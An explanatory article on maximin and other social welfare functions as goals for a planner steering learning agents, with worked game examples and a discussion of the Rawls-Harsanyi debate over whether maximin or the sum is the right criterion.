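# Maximin and other social welfare functions as goals for steering learning agents

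## The setting: learning agents, a planner and a welfare function

A social welfare function combines measures of how well each member of a group is doing into one number for the whole group. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the term in 1938, and economists have mostly used such functions to judge taxes, prices and public spending. Computer scientists now also use them as the goal of a planner that tries to steer learning agents. A learning agent, or learner, is a system that changes its behaviour over repeated play to raise its own reward. The planner may be a regulator, the operator of a platform or another learning program. It can pay the agents, tax them or bind them by rules and then wait for them to adapt, but it cannot choose their actions.

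Most planners in this literature try to maximize the sum of the agents' rewards, a goal the economist John Harsanyi defended. The sum is convenient, but it ignores how rewards are distributed. The best-known alternative, maximin welfare, maximizes the reward of the worst-off agent. It is often called "Rawlsian" after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the least advantaged. Families of other functions lie between these two, and a planner who switches from one function to another can steer the same agents to quite different outcomes.

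### Agents that learn and a planner that pays

The standard model is a Markov game, which has a set of agents, a set of possible world states, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all the agents act at once. Their joint action and the current state determine each agent's reward and the probability of moving to each possible next state. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses this version, while other papers let each agent see only part of the state.

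An agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each situation, a probability for each action. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. What matters for planning is the expected return of agent i:

V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

Here r_i(t) is agent i's reward at step t. V_i depends on every agent's policy, not just agent i's own, which makes the problem hard.

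Learning means changing the policy so that V_i goes up. The simplest method is gradient ascent. The agent describes its policy by adjustable numbers, finds the direction of change that would raise V_i fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. This doesn't require the agent to know what the others want. In the model in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), each agent knows its own payoff function, sees what everyone is currently doing, and follows the gradient of its payoff at its own speed.

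The planner adds an incentive payment, positive or negative, to agent i's own reward. The payment may depend on what all the agents did, and the agent learns to increase the sum of the two. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) set the problem up this way in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, where the planner is itself a learning agent. They note that the task is easy in principle if payments are unlimited, because the planner can pay each agent the sum of everyone else's rewards, which gives all the agents the same goal. Because real planners have budgets, Yan and colleagues require the payments to add up to zero whatever the agents do, so that the planner only moves money around. They also require that no agent end up below a baseline, such as its payoff without the scheme, because an agent that expected to lose could leave.

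The planner judges the result by W(V_1, …, V_N), where W is the social welfare function and N is the number of agents. Unless the text says otherwise, V_i is the return from agent i's own rewards, before payments. Leaving payments out makes no difference if the planner maximises the sum and the payments cancel out. It makes a large difference for maximin, because if payments were included, a payment to the worst-off agent would raise the minimum directly, even if no agent changed its behaviour.

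### Social dilemmas

Much of the interest in planners comes from social dilemmas, games in which all gain from mutual cooperation but each has a reason to defect. The smallest example has two agents, one step, and two actions, cooperate and defect. Four numbers describe it:

- R (reward) goes to each agent if both cooperate.
- P (punishment) goes to each if both defect.
- T (temptation) goes to an agent that defects against a cooperator.
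- S (sucker) goes to the cooperator in that case.

Baumann and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), cooperating with a defector (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (R > (T + S)/2). There must also be some reason to defect, either T > R or P > S. They call T − R greed, which is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S fear, which is the gain from defecting when the other agent also defects.

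Those two numbers are enough to predict which way a learner will move. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability c. Cooperating earns cR + (1 − c)S on average and defecting earns cT + (1 − c)P. Subtract the first from the second, and the advantage of defecting is

c × greed + (1 − c) × fear.

If it is positive, gradient ascent pushes the learner towards defection. The three textbook dilemmas differ in the signs.

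| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | if c is above one half |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | if c is below one half |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two gradient learners end up defecting from any starting point, and each receives 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. A planner can prevent this by adding a bonus of 2 for every act of cooperation. R becomes 5 and S becomes 2, so greed and fear both fall to −1 and cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

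The choice of W has not mattered so far, because mutual cooperation gives (3, 3), which has the highest sum, minimum and product of any outcome in the game. The functions disagree only about how to rank the bad outcomes. Exploitation, at (4, 0), has a higher sum than mutual defection, at (1, 1), but a lower minimum. A planner in a symmetric dilemma therefore doesn't need to specify which function it is maximising. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) makes much the same observation about the dilemmas that dominate research on multi-agent learning, which have a single obvious notion of cooperation. For the functions to select different best outcomes, the game must have several good outcomes that favour different agents.

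### Six welfare functions

In the table below, V_(1) is the lowest return, V_(2) the second lowest, and so on up to V_(N).

| Function | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V_1 + V_2 + … + V_N | any gain, equally, whoever gets it |
| Maximin | min(V_1, …, V_N) | only a gain for the worst-off agent |
| Leximin | compare V_(1); if equal, compare V_(2); and so on | a gain for the worst-off agent first, then for the next |
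| Nash | V_1 × V_2 × … × V_N | any gain, in proportion to what the agent already has |
| Alpha-fair | Σ V_i^(1−α) / (1−α), or Σ log V_i if α = 1 | any gain, more so for a poorer agent, to a degree that α sets |
| Generalised Gini | w_1 V_(1) + … + w_N V_(N), with w_1 > … > w_N > 0 | any gain, more so for an agent of lower rank |

Leximin differs from the other welfare functions because it is a ranking of lists of returns that no single number can represent. It matters mainly because it breaks ties in maximin, which ranks two outcomes equally when the worst-off agent is equally badly off in both.

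Nash welfare often takes a second form, (V_1 − d_1) × … × (V_N − d_N), where the fallback d_i is what agent i gets if the agents fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues use this form for bargaining between two agents. In both forms, every factor must be positive. Two agents with returns of −3 each have a product of 9, while returns of 2 each give only 4, so a planner who applies the formula to a game with losses without checking this condition can steer the agents towards large losses.

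Alpha-fair welfare includes several of these functions as special or limiting cases. At α = 0 it is the plain sum, at α = 1 it ranks outcomes exactly as Nash welfare does, and as α grows without limit it approaches maximin, as *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) sets out. A small gain to agent i raises total welfare by V_i^(−α) per unit of return. If one agent has half the return of another, a unit gained by the poorer agent counts the same as a unit gained by the richer one at α = 0, twice as much at α = 1, four times as much at α = 2, and about a thousand times as much at α = 10. In the maximin limit, this ratio is infinite, and no gain to the richer agent, however large, can make up for any loss to the poorer one.

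The same family also appears as generalised p-means, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) use in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. A p-mean raises every return to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 − α, it ranks outcomes just as alpha-fair welfare does, so the sum corresponds to p = 1, Nash welfare to p = 0 and maximin to p = −∞. Kim and colleagues report that no other class of functions meets a short list of axioms, including symmetry and independence of scale. This is a good reason to choose a function from the family, but it doesn't help in deciding which one. According to *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024), it is often unclear in advance which α suits an application.

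The generalised Gini function also ranges from the sum to maximin, but it weights returns by rank instead of raising them to a power. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) lists the limiting cases. The function becomes maximin when all the weight is on the lowest return. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, it ranks outcomes as leximin does. Equal weights give the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. Unlike the powers in alpha-fair welfare, ranks work with negative returns.

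### Three properties

Papers on fair learning usually test a welfare function against three requirements. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) calls them efficiency, impartiality and equity. The older economic terms are Pareto optimality, anonymity and the Pigou-Dalton principle.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome gives some agent more and no agent less. A welfare function respects this if it goes up whenever one agent gains and nobody loses. The sum, leximin and the generalised Gini function meet this condition, and so do Nash and alpha-fair welfare with finite α as long as all returns are positive. Plain maximin doesn't, although it never ranks the worse outcome higher. It rates (1, 5) and (1, 100) the same, so a maximin planner has no reason to prefer the second. Stastny and colleagues correctly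 list egalitarian welfare as Pareto optimal because they define it as the highest minimum among the Pareto-optimal outcomes, so their definition already breaks such ties.

Anonymity means that W does not change if the agents swap places, so (4, 1) and (1, 4) are equally good. All six functions are anonymous. One of the examples Yan and colleagues use, a weighted sum with a fixed priority for each named agent, is not. Generalised Gini weights are assigned by rank, so whichever agent is worst off gets the largest weight.

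The Pigou-Dalton principle requires W to rise when a better-off agent transfers to a worse-off one an amount smaller than the gap between them. For example, transferring 1 unit turns (4, 1) into (3, 2). The minimum rises from 1 to 2, the product from 4 to 6, and a Gini function with weights 0.6 and 0.4 from 2.2 to 2.4. The sum stays at 5, so it does not satisfy the strict form of the principle. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about linear functions in general, which it describes as efficient and impartial but generally not equitable.

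Maximin passes this test with two agents but can fail it with three, because the transfer may not involve the worst-off agent. For example, turning (1, 4, 8) into (1, 5, 7) narrows the gap between the upper two and leaves the minimum unchanged. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, finds that maximin lacks two of the three properties he requires of a fair function, and recommends leximin as the better version. The generalised Gini function passes the transfer test, as do Nash welfare and alpha-fair welfare with any finite α above 0 when returns are positive.

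| Function | Pareto optimality | Anonymity | Pigou-Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no (indifferent to transfers) |
| Maximin | only with a tie-break | yes | not if the transfer misses the worst-off |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes |
| Nash | yes, if returns are positive | yes | yes, if returns are positive |
| Alpha-fair, α above 0 and finite | yes, if returns are positive | yes | yes, if returns are positive |
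| Generalised Gini | yes | yes | yes |

Four functions in the table pass everything, so the three properties cannot settle which one a planner should use.

### A worked example

Stastny and colleagues use a small game in which the best outcome depends on the welfare function. Two agents each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Both matching outcomes are Pareto optimal, since switching from one to the other helps one agent and hurts the other. Once the agents have settled on a concert, neither has a reason to switch alone, since it would then get nothing, so their only conflict is over which concert to choose.

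Suppose the agents can both see a coin that comes up Bach with probability q, and both follow it. (The coin has to be public. If each tossed a fair coin in private they would miss each other half the time, and the returns would drop to 1.5 and 0.75.) The expected returns are

V_1 = 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

V_2 = 1q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

Increasing q gives the first agent twice as much as it takes from the second, which is never the richer of the two. The planner therefore only has to decide whether two units of gain to the richer agent justify one unit of loss to the poorer one.

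The sum V_1 + V_2 = 4 + q increases with q, so the best choice is q = 1, which means always choosing Bach and gives returns of (4, 1).

The minimum return is V_2 = 2 − q, which decreases over the whole range of q. Maximin therefore leads to q = 0, which means always Stravinsky and returns of (2, 2).

Nash welfare is (2 + 2q)(2 − q) = 4 + 2q − 2q². Its slope, 2 − 4q, is zero at q = 0.5, so a fair coin is best, with returns (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5. The fallback here is zero for both agents, so each agent's gain equals its return. If the second agent would get 1 without an agreement, the product of the gains would be (2 + 2q)(1 − q) = 2 − 2q², and the best q would drop to 0, raising the second agent's return from 1.5 to 2.

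For alpha-fair welfare, compare what a small increase in q does to each side. The first agent gains 2 units, each of which counts V_1^(−α); the second loses 1 unit, which counts V_2^(−α). The two balance when (V_1/V_2)^α = 2, that is, when

(2 + 2q) / (2 − q) = 2^(1/α).

If k is the right-hand side, solving for q gives q = 2(k − 1)/(k + 2). At α = 1, k is 2 and q is 0.5, as expected. At α = 2, k is about 1.41 and q is about 0.24. At α = 0.5, k is 4 and q is 1. For smaller α the formula gives a probability above 1, which means that the first agent's gain still outweighs the loss at q = 1, so the planner stays there. A planner with a mild aversion to inequality thus behaves like a utilitarian one. As α grows, q falls but stays above 0 for every finite α; at α = 10 it is about 0.05.

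| q | Returns | Sum | Product | Minimum | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1 | sum; alpha-fair up to α = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Nash |
| 0.24 | (2.49, 1.76) | 4.24 | 4.37 | 1.76 | alpha-fair at α = 2 |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 | maximin and leximin |

The sum column also shows how much each choice reduces the total. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) uses a standard measure of this reduction, the price of fairness, which compares the total under a fair allocation with the largest total available. As a share of that largest total, the loss in this game is 20% for maximin and 10% for Nash welfare.

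The generalised Gini function behaves less smoothly. With weight w_1 on the poorer agent and 1 − w_1 on the richer one, it equals 2 + q(2 − 3w_1). The best q is 1 if w_1 is below two thirds and 0 if it is above, and at exactly two thirds every q is equally good. Raising the weight from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore moves the agents from one end of the range to the other. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in their p can also lead to dramatically different policies. This happens in the same game if the agents have no coin and must settle on one concert, because the best choice under alpha-fair welfare then switches from Bach to Stravinsky as α passes 1.

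W(V_1, …, V_N) averages over chance first and then applies the welfare function, but a planner could instead work out the welfare of each actual result and average those. With Nash welfare, Bach gives 4 × 1 = 4 and Stravinsky gives 2 × 2 = 4, so every coin scores 4 this way and the fair one loses its advantage. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that only averaging first can properly guarantee fair treatment. Kim and colleagues favor averaging first when a policy runs many times, so that rewards accumulate, and averaging last when only a single run matters. Their rule seems better, because an agent that loses the only toss gets 1 rather than the 1.5 it expected beforehand.

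The discussion so far assumes that each agent keeps its own reward. If the planner can transfer rewards between agents, and counts the transfers in its welfare function, the maximin and utilitarian planners no longer conflict in this game. Suppose the agents always go to Bach and the planner transfers 1.5 from the first agent to the second. Each then has 2.5, which is better for both than Stravinsky, so both planners can choose Bach. This works because the transfer doesn't change the agents' choices, but a planner cannot count on that once agents learn to avoid a tax.

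### What the planner needs

To do any of this a planner needs a welfare function, a way to change the agents' incentives, and some knowledge of the agents.

The rate of cooperation is not an adequate substitute for the welfare function. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) studies rewards and punishments in populations that play social dilemmas, and finds that the incentives that are best for the rate of cooperation differ systematically from those that are best for total payoff net of the institution's spending. They differ even when the goal is a plain sum, which ignores how payoffs are distributed.

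A planner can change incentives without using money. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi study a mediator whose only power is to decide which agent moves first. In their two-agent example, whoever moves first gets its favourite outcome, with a payoff of 2 for itself and 1 for the other agent. Alternating who moves first gives both agents an average of 1.5, the highest possible minimum, whereas always letting the same agent move first leaves the other with 1 in every round.

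The harder requirement is knowledge. To predict what a payment will do, the planner needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the agents choose and learn. It also usually lacks the agents' private information. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) treats a planner who does not know the agents' costs, so it cannot compute the best incentives directly and has to learn about the agents while steering them. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026) adjusts the incentives without using that private information. In both cases, however, the planner's goal is a known function of what the agents do, such as a target level of traffic. A maximin planner has a harder problem because its goal depends on the agents' returns, which are part of what it cannot see.

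The concert game shows how much the planner's choice can depend on the scale of an agent's rewards. Suppose the second agent's rewards are three times as large as the planner thought, so that Bach gives (4, 3) and Stravinsky gives (2, 6). The sum is now 8 − q, which is largest at q = 0. The minimum is largest where 2 + 2q = 6 − 3q, at q = 0.8. The utilitarian planner therefore moves from always choosing Bach to always choosing Stravinsky, while the maximin planner moves from always choosing Stravinsky to choosing Bach with probability 0.8. Only Nash welfare still leads to the fair coin, because tripling one factor triples the product at every q. The second agent would choose the same concert as before in every situation, so a planner who watches only its choices cannot tell the two cases apart.

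## Choosing the function: arguments for and against maximin

Several welfare functions satisfy efficiency, impartiality and equity, so a planner needs another reason to prefer one of them. Most of the reasons go back to a dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi, who both asked what a rational person would choose for a society without knowing which place in it they would occupy. Rawls thought the person would make the worst place as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare, which for a fixed number of people is the same as maximising the sum.

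### Rawls's argument

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines a meeting, the original position, at which people agree on the principles that will govern their society. They sit behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about psychology and economics but not their own talents, class, religion or aims. They compare the main conceptions of justice in pairs, and Rawls argues that they would settle on two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and if the inequalities satisfy the difference principle, which requires them to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible.

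Rawls's best-known argument uses maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Rawls did not think this a good rule in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he set three conditions for using it. The parties must have little or no basis for estimating probabilities. The option that maximin selects must guarantee a result they can live with, so that they care relatively little about getting more. The other options must carry the risk of results they could not accept. Rawls held that the original position meets all three, because the choice fixes everyone's prospects for life and nobody can reopen it. He later gave the condition about probabilities only a minor role.

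The argument works well against a principle that might sacrifice someone's freedom of conscience for a larger total. It is weaker against a principle that guarantees the liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum income, and maximises the average beyond that. The worst position in such a society is also tolerable, so the third condition fails, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy maximin is not a rational strategy for that comparison. Rawls therefore needed other arguments for the difference principle itself. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the equity criterion and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and set out to defend the criterion without the rule.

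Rawls also appeals to what he calls the strains of commitment. The parties can honestly agree only to terms they expect to live by, and he doubts that those at the bottom of a utilitarian society could willingly accept worse prospects so that richer people could gain more.

Another argument appeals to reciprocity, starting from an equal division of income and wealth and asking which departures from it everyone could accept. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that the existing distribution is not the benchmark because unequal bargaining power from past injustices would taint any gains measured from it. Suppose two groups start at 10 each. Higher pay for the first group raises output, and both groups gain, moving first to (14, 12) and then to (20, 15). A further step to (30, 13) would raise the total from 35 to 43, but the difference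 principle stops at (20, 15) because the richer group would then be gaining at the poorer group's expense.

### Why the difference principle is not "maximise the smallest reward"

A planner who maximises min(V_1, …, V_N) keeps the form of Rawls's difference principle but applies it to nearly entirely different things. Economists did the same earlier. Edgren (1995), in *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics*, complains that they treat the difference principle as the essence of Rawls's work and misuse it to judge particular allocations.

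Rawls measures advantage by primary goods, not satisfaction. Primary goods are things people need whatever their aims: rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. He defended this measure in "Social unity and primary goods", a chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982). Being miserable on an ordinary income because of expensive tastes does not make someone one of the least advantaged. A learner's return is closer to satisfaction than to a primary good, since it measures how well things went by the agent's own reward function.

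His principle also governs only what he calls the basic structure: the constitution, the system of property and markets, and the family. That includes a tax code but not the order in which two vehicles cross a junction. The principle compares groups by their prospects over a whole life. Shenoy and Martin formalise this by dividing a society into economic classes, each with a representative person, and ranking societies by applying leximin to the representatives. On that reading, an agent that comes last in one episode through bad luck has no special claim.

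Finally, Rawls ranks the difference principle below the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. A planner whose only goal is to maximize the smallest return may restrict what any agent can do whenever this raises the minimum, however slightly. Rawls forbids restricting basic liberties for such gains. So the planner can't simply borrow his conclusion, and has to check which of the arguments still work when what is distributed is reward.

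### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Harsanyi proposed a version of the veil of ignorance in 1953, before Rawls published his. A person choosing between societies imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in them. In a society of N people, each chance is 1/N, so a person who maximises expected utility values the society at its average utility, (V_1 + … + V_N)/N. Rawls objects that the parties have no basis for any probabilities. But Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, notes that the equal odds can express the moral principle that everyone's interests get the same weight in advance, rather than an estimate of who the person is likely to be.

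His second argument, the aggregation theorem of 1955, needs no veil at all. It has three premises:

- Each individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- So do society's preferences.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

These premises imply that social utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, a_1V_1 + … + a_NV_N, plus a constant. By the third premise, social utility depends only on these expected utilities, so it is some function F(V_1, …, V_N). By the other two, tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each V_i and social utility. F of an average must therefore equal the average of the F values, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property. The theorem does not determine the weights. To get the plain sum, Harsanyi also has to put the individuals' utilities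 on a common scale and treat the individuals alike.

Maximin must break one of the premises, as an example with two agents and one indivisible prize shows. Giving the prize to the first agent yields returns of (1, 0), giving it to the second yields (0, 1), and tossing a coin for it yields expected returns of (0.5, 0.5). A planner who maximises the smallest expected return prefers the coin toss to either sure thing. No expected-utility maximiser can do that, because the value of a coin toss lies between the values of its two results. If the planner instead takes the minimum return in each actual result and averages those minimums, the toss for the single prize scores 0, while a toss that gives either both agents a prize or neither scores 0.5. The planner then prefers the second toss, although every agent is indifferent between the two because each has the same even chance of a prize in both.

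The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that Harsanyi's second premise is wrong, because the coin gives both people a fair chance and the outright gift does not. That seems right where chances matter in themselves. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem only represent choices between lotteries, and that the theorem does not show that they measure welfare. This gap is narrower for learning agents in one respect, because an agent is built to raise its expected return, but whether that return deserves anyone's concern is a separate question.

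In a 1975 paper, Harsanyi uses examples to argue against maximin. In one, someone in New York has a tedious, badly paid job and is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires staying in New York. He argues against the difference principle with the case of a doctor who has one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and one dying of cancer. The drug would do far more for the otherwise healthy patient, but giving priority to the worst-off means treating the one with cancer. Harsanyi concludes that Rawls's theory discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune of any kind, such as health, income or talent.

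Rawls had conceded the general point about gambling and gave his own example. One option gives either 0 or n, and another gives either 1/n or 1. Maximin picks the second option however large n is, even though at n = 100 and even odds it averages about 0.5 and the first averages 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends maximin here by arguing that the sensible choice depends on the stakes. If a person needs 1/n to stay alive, choosing the second option is rational, and the original position resembles that case more than an ordinary bet. Rawls answered the antibiotic example by saying that his principle governs institutions, not individual medical decisions. Harsanyi found this odd because he thought a basic moral principle should not change with the number of people it covers.

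Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither man made a technical mistake. Rawls modeled autonomy and reciprocity, Harsanyi modeled impersonal concern, and each model's conclusion reflects the ideal it started from. That is probably the fairest reading of the philosophy, but the case for extreme caution is mostly lost when a planner steers learners through a repeated game, because the planner can estimate probabilities from past episodes and change the incentives later. The case still holds where a low return causes irreversible harm, such as a bankrupt firm or a household cut off from power. The reciprocity argument applies better to the planner, because it concerns who gains at whose expense and not how to choose under risk.

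### A test with ten agents

Suppose a planner must choose between two outcomes. In the unequal one, one agent gets 1.00 and nine get 100 each. In the poor one, all ten get 1.01. A maximin planner picks the poor outcome, giving up 890.9 units of total return so that one agent can gain 0.01. Leximin picks the same outcome, since the two minimum returns are not tied.

In 1973, the economist Kenneth Arrow questioned Rawls's reasoning from his general theory to maximin. He also gave a medical example in which a maximin planner would have to provide a treatment that keeps a few people barely alive, even though its cost reduces everyone else to poverty.

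Rawls replied that he did not intend the difference principle for examples of this sort, because in a real society with open positions and working markets, large gains at the top bring some gain at the bottom, or a tax can bring it. The example partly supports him, since moving one unit from one of the nine rich agents to the poor one would give the poor one 2, nearly twice what it would get in the poor outcome. But this defence depends on a wide choice of institutions. In a fixed game, the planner may have only these two outcomes to choose from if nobody can transfer rewards or if the welfare function counts returns before payments.

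A fair test should also include a case that counts against the sum. In a third outcome, all ten agents get 90. The total is 900, one less than in the unequal outcome, so a utilitarian planner leaves one agent at 1 to gain one unit overall.

| Rule | Unequal (1, then nine at 100) or poor (ten at 1.01)? | Unequal or rich and equal (ten at 90)? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | unequal, 901 to 10.1 | unequal, 901 to 900 |
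| Maximin, leximin | poor | rich and equal |
| Priority to the worse off (sum of square roots) | unequal, 91 to 10.05 | rich and equal, 94.9 to 91 |
| Nash welfare | unequal, 10^18 to 1.1 | rich and equal, 3.5 × 10^19 to 10^18 |
| Highest average with a floor of 1 | unequal | unequal |

The rules in the third and fourth rows give the answer most people would want in both columns. The third is based on an idea the philosopher Derek Parfit called "priority". A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. The square root is one way to express this, and is alpha-fair welfare with α = 0.5. Nash welfare gives even more priority to the worse off.

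Approximating maximin takes much more priority for the worst off than ordinary concern for the poor implies. In the first column, a planner using alpha-fair welfare switches from the unequal outcome to maximin's choice only when α passes about 232. α can also be read as the risk aversion of a person with an equal chance of being any of the ten, and economists who estimate that coefficient from people's choices usually find single digits. With a generalised Gini function, the planner switches only if about 99.99% of the weight falls on the lowest return.

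Combining a floor with the average is the easiest compromise to explain, but the floor is the hardest to set. A floor of 1 permits everything the sum permits. A floor of 1.005 rules out the unequal outcome, so the planner falls back on the poor one. A floor of 50 permits only the rich and equal outcome. The rule works if some level has independent meaning, such as subsistence or the cost of staying in business, but an abstract game may have no such level.

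### What each function must compare

All these sums and minimums assume that the planner can compare different agents' returns. Sen set out the possible assumptions about comparability in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Each assumption specifies which changes of scale carry no information, and the planner's ranking must stay the same under those changes.

Suppose first that the planner can compare units but not levels. It knows that a gain of 1 means the same for each agent, but not whether an agent at 4 is better off than an agent at 1. Each agent's zero point is then arbitrary, so the planner may shift it. For example, subtracting 2 from the first agent's scale and 1 from the second's turns the outcomes (4, 1) and (2, 3) into (2, 0) and (0, 2). These differ only in which agent gets 2, so by anonymity the planner must be indifferent between them, and therefore between the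 original outcomes. The same kind of shift works for any two outcomes with equal totals. If the planner also accepts Pareto optimality, it must prefer the outcome with the larger total. This gives utilitarian welfare without relying on risk or a veil of ignorance. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved the general result in 1977.

Suppose the planner can compare welfare levels but not units, so it knows who is worse off than whom but not by how much. Its preferences must then stay the same when everyone's welfare is rescaled in the same way, as long as the rescaling keeps the order. Say the planner prefers (2, 3) to (1, 3.1). A rescaling can leave 1, 2 and 3 where they are and send 3.1 to 1,000, so the planner must also prefer (2, 3) to (1, 1000). If it favours the poorer agent in one such case, it must do so in all of them. Peter Hammond turned this into an axiom in 1976. It says that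 if a change affects only two agents, and the poorer one gains and stays poorer while the richer one loses, the change is an improvement whatever the amounts. Together with Pareto optimality, anonymity and a condition that other possible outcomes don't matter, the axiom yields leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin from comparable levels, a minimal demand for equity and the requirement that agents whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it.

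Nash welfare needs neither kind of comparison if the planner has a fallback return d_i for each agent. Changing an agent's zero point shifts V_i and d_i equally, so its gain V_i − d_i stays the same. Changing its unit, as when we tripled the second agent's rewards in the concert game, multiplies the product of the gains by the same number for every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

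| Function | Change of scale that leaves the ranking alone | What the planner must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | V_i becomes a_i + bV_i | units |
| Maximin, leximin | V_i becomes f(V_i), with one increasing f for all | levels |
| Generalised Gini | V_i becomes a + bV_i | levels and units |
| Alpha-fair, for most α | V_i becomes bV_i | levels and units, from a meaningful zero |
| Nash, with a fallback | V_i becomes a_i + b_iV_i, and d_i likewise | neither |

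(Here b and every b_i are positive.)

Given these results, a planner who can compare only levels across agents cannot use the ten-agent test to object to maximin, because calling 0.01 a trivial gain and 99 an enormous loss assumes comparable units. A planner who trusts the numbers enough to find the maximin answer absurd already has the information to use one of the intermediate functions, and so has little justification for using maximin.

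The freedom that Nash welfare offers also makes its ethical justification depend entirely on the choice of fallback. If d_i is what agent i would get without an agreement, an agent in a strong position keeps its advantage. Rawls's reason for starting from an equal division, as Otsuka presents it, is a reason against preserving such advantages. Whether an agent's behaviour can reveal its units, levels or fallback is a separate problem.

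### Agents, or the people they serve

It is also unclear whether an artificial agent's reward measures anything that justice is about. Rawls's principles apply to people who can form and revise a conception of a good life and who have a sense of justice. Harsanyi sums the utilities of people who have their own preferences. A designer writes an agent's reward function to produce useful behaviour, and often picks its scale for convenience. Dividing all of an agent's rewards by ten leaves its best policy unchanged but may make it the worst-off agent in the group. A developer who knew that the planner used maximin welfare would therefore have a reason to scale down their agent's rewards.

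If some artificial agents have welfare, their returns might matter morally, but it would take a further argument to show that the returns measure that welfare. A more common reason to care about the returns is that they stand in for what happens to people. In that case the planner should count people rather than agents, which can change whom it helps. Suppose one firm runs three delivery agents with returns of 1, 6 and 6, and a second firm runs a single agent with a return of 4. A maximin planner that counts agents helps the first firm, because its agent with a return of 1 is the worst-off, even though that firm is richer overall. If the planner counts firms instead, it compares totals of 13 and 4 and helps the second. Maximizing the sum or average over agents can also favor the wrong firm, because a firm can gain influence by splitting one agent into several.

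Engineers also use maximin for reasons unrelated to justice, such as keeping every part of a network working. This is a good use, and it doesn't depend on Rawls's arguments.

### Letting the governed choose

If arguments don't settle the choice, a planner could ask the people who will live with the result. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran the original position as a laboratory experiment in the 1980s, reported in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Small groups learned about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average subject to a floor, and maximise the average subject to a limit on the gap between top and bottom. The groups discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then assigned members to income classes at random and paid them accordingly. More than three quarters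 of the groups chose the average with a floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

This result is evidence against the claim that people want maximin behind a veil of ignorance. It is weaker evidence against Rawls, because the experiment could not reproduce his conditions. The stakes were small sums of money, and no option threatened anyone's liberties. The groups also chose nearly the same principle that the argument for maximin fails to rule out.

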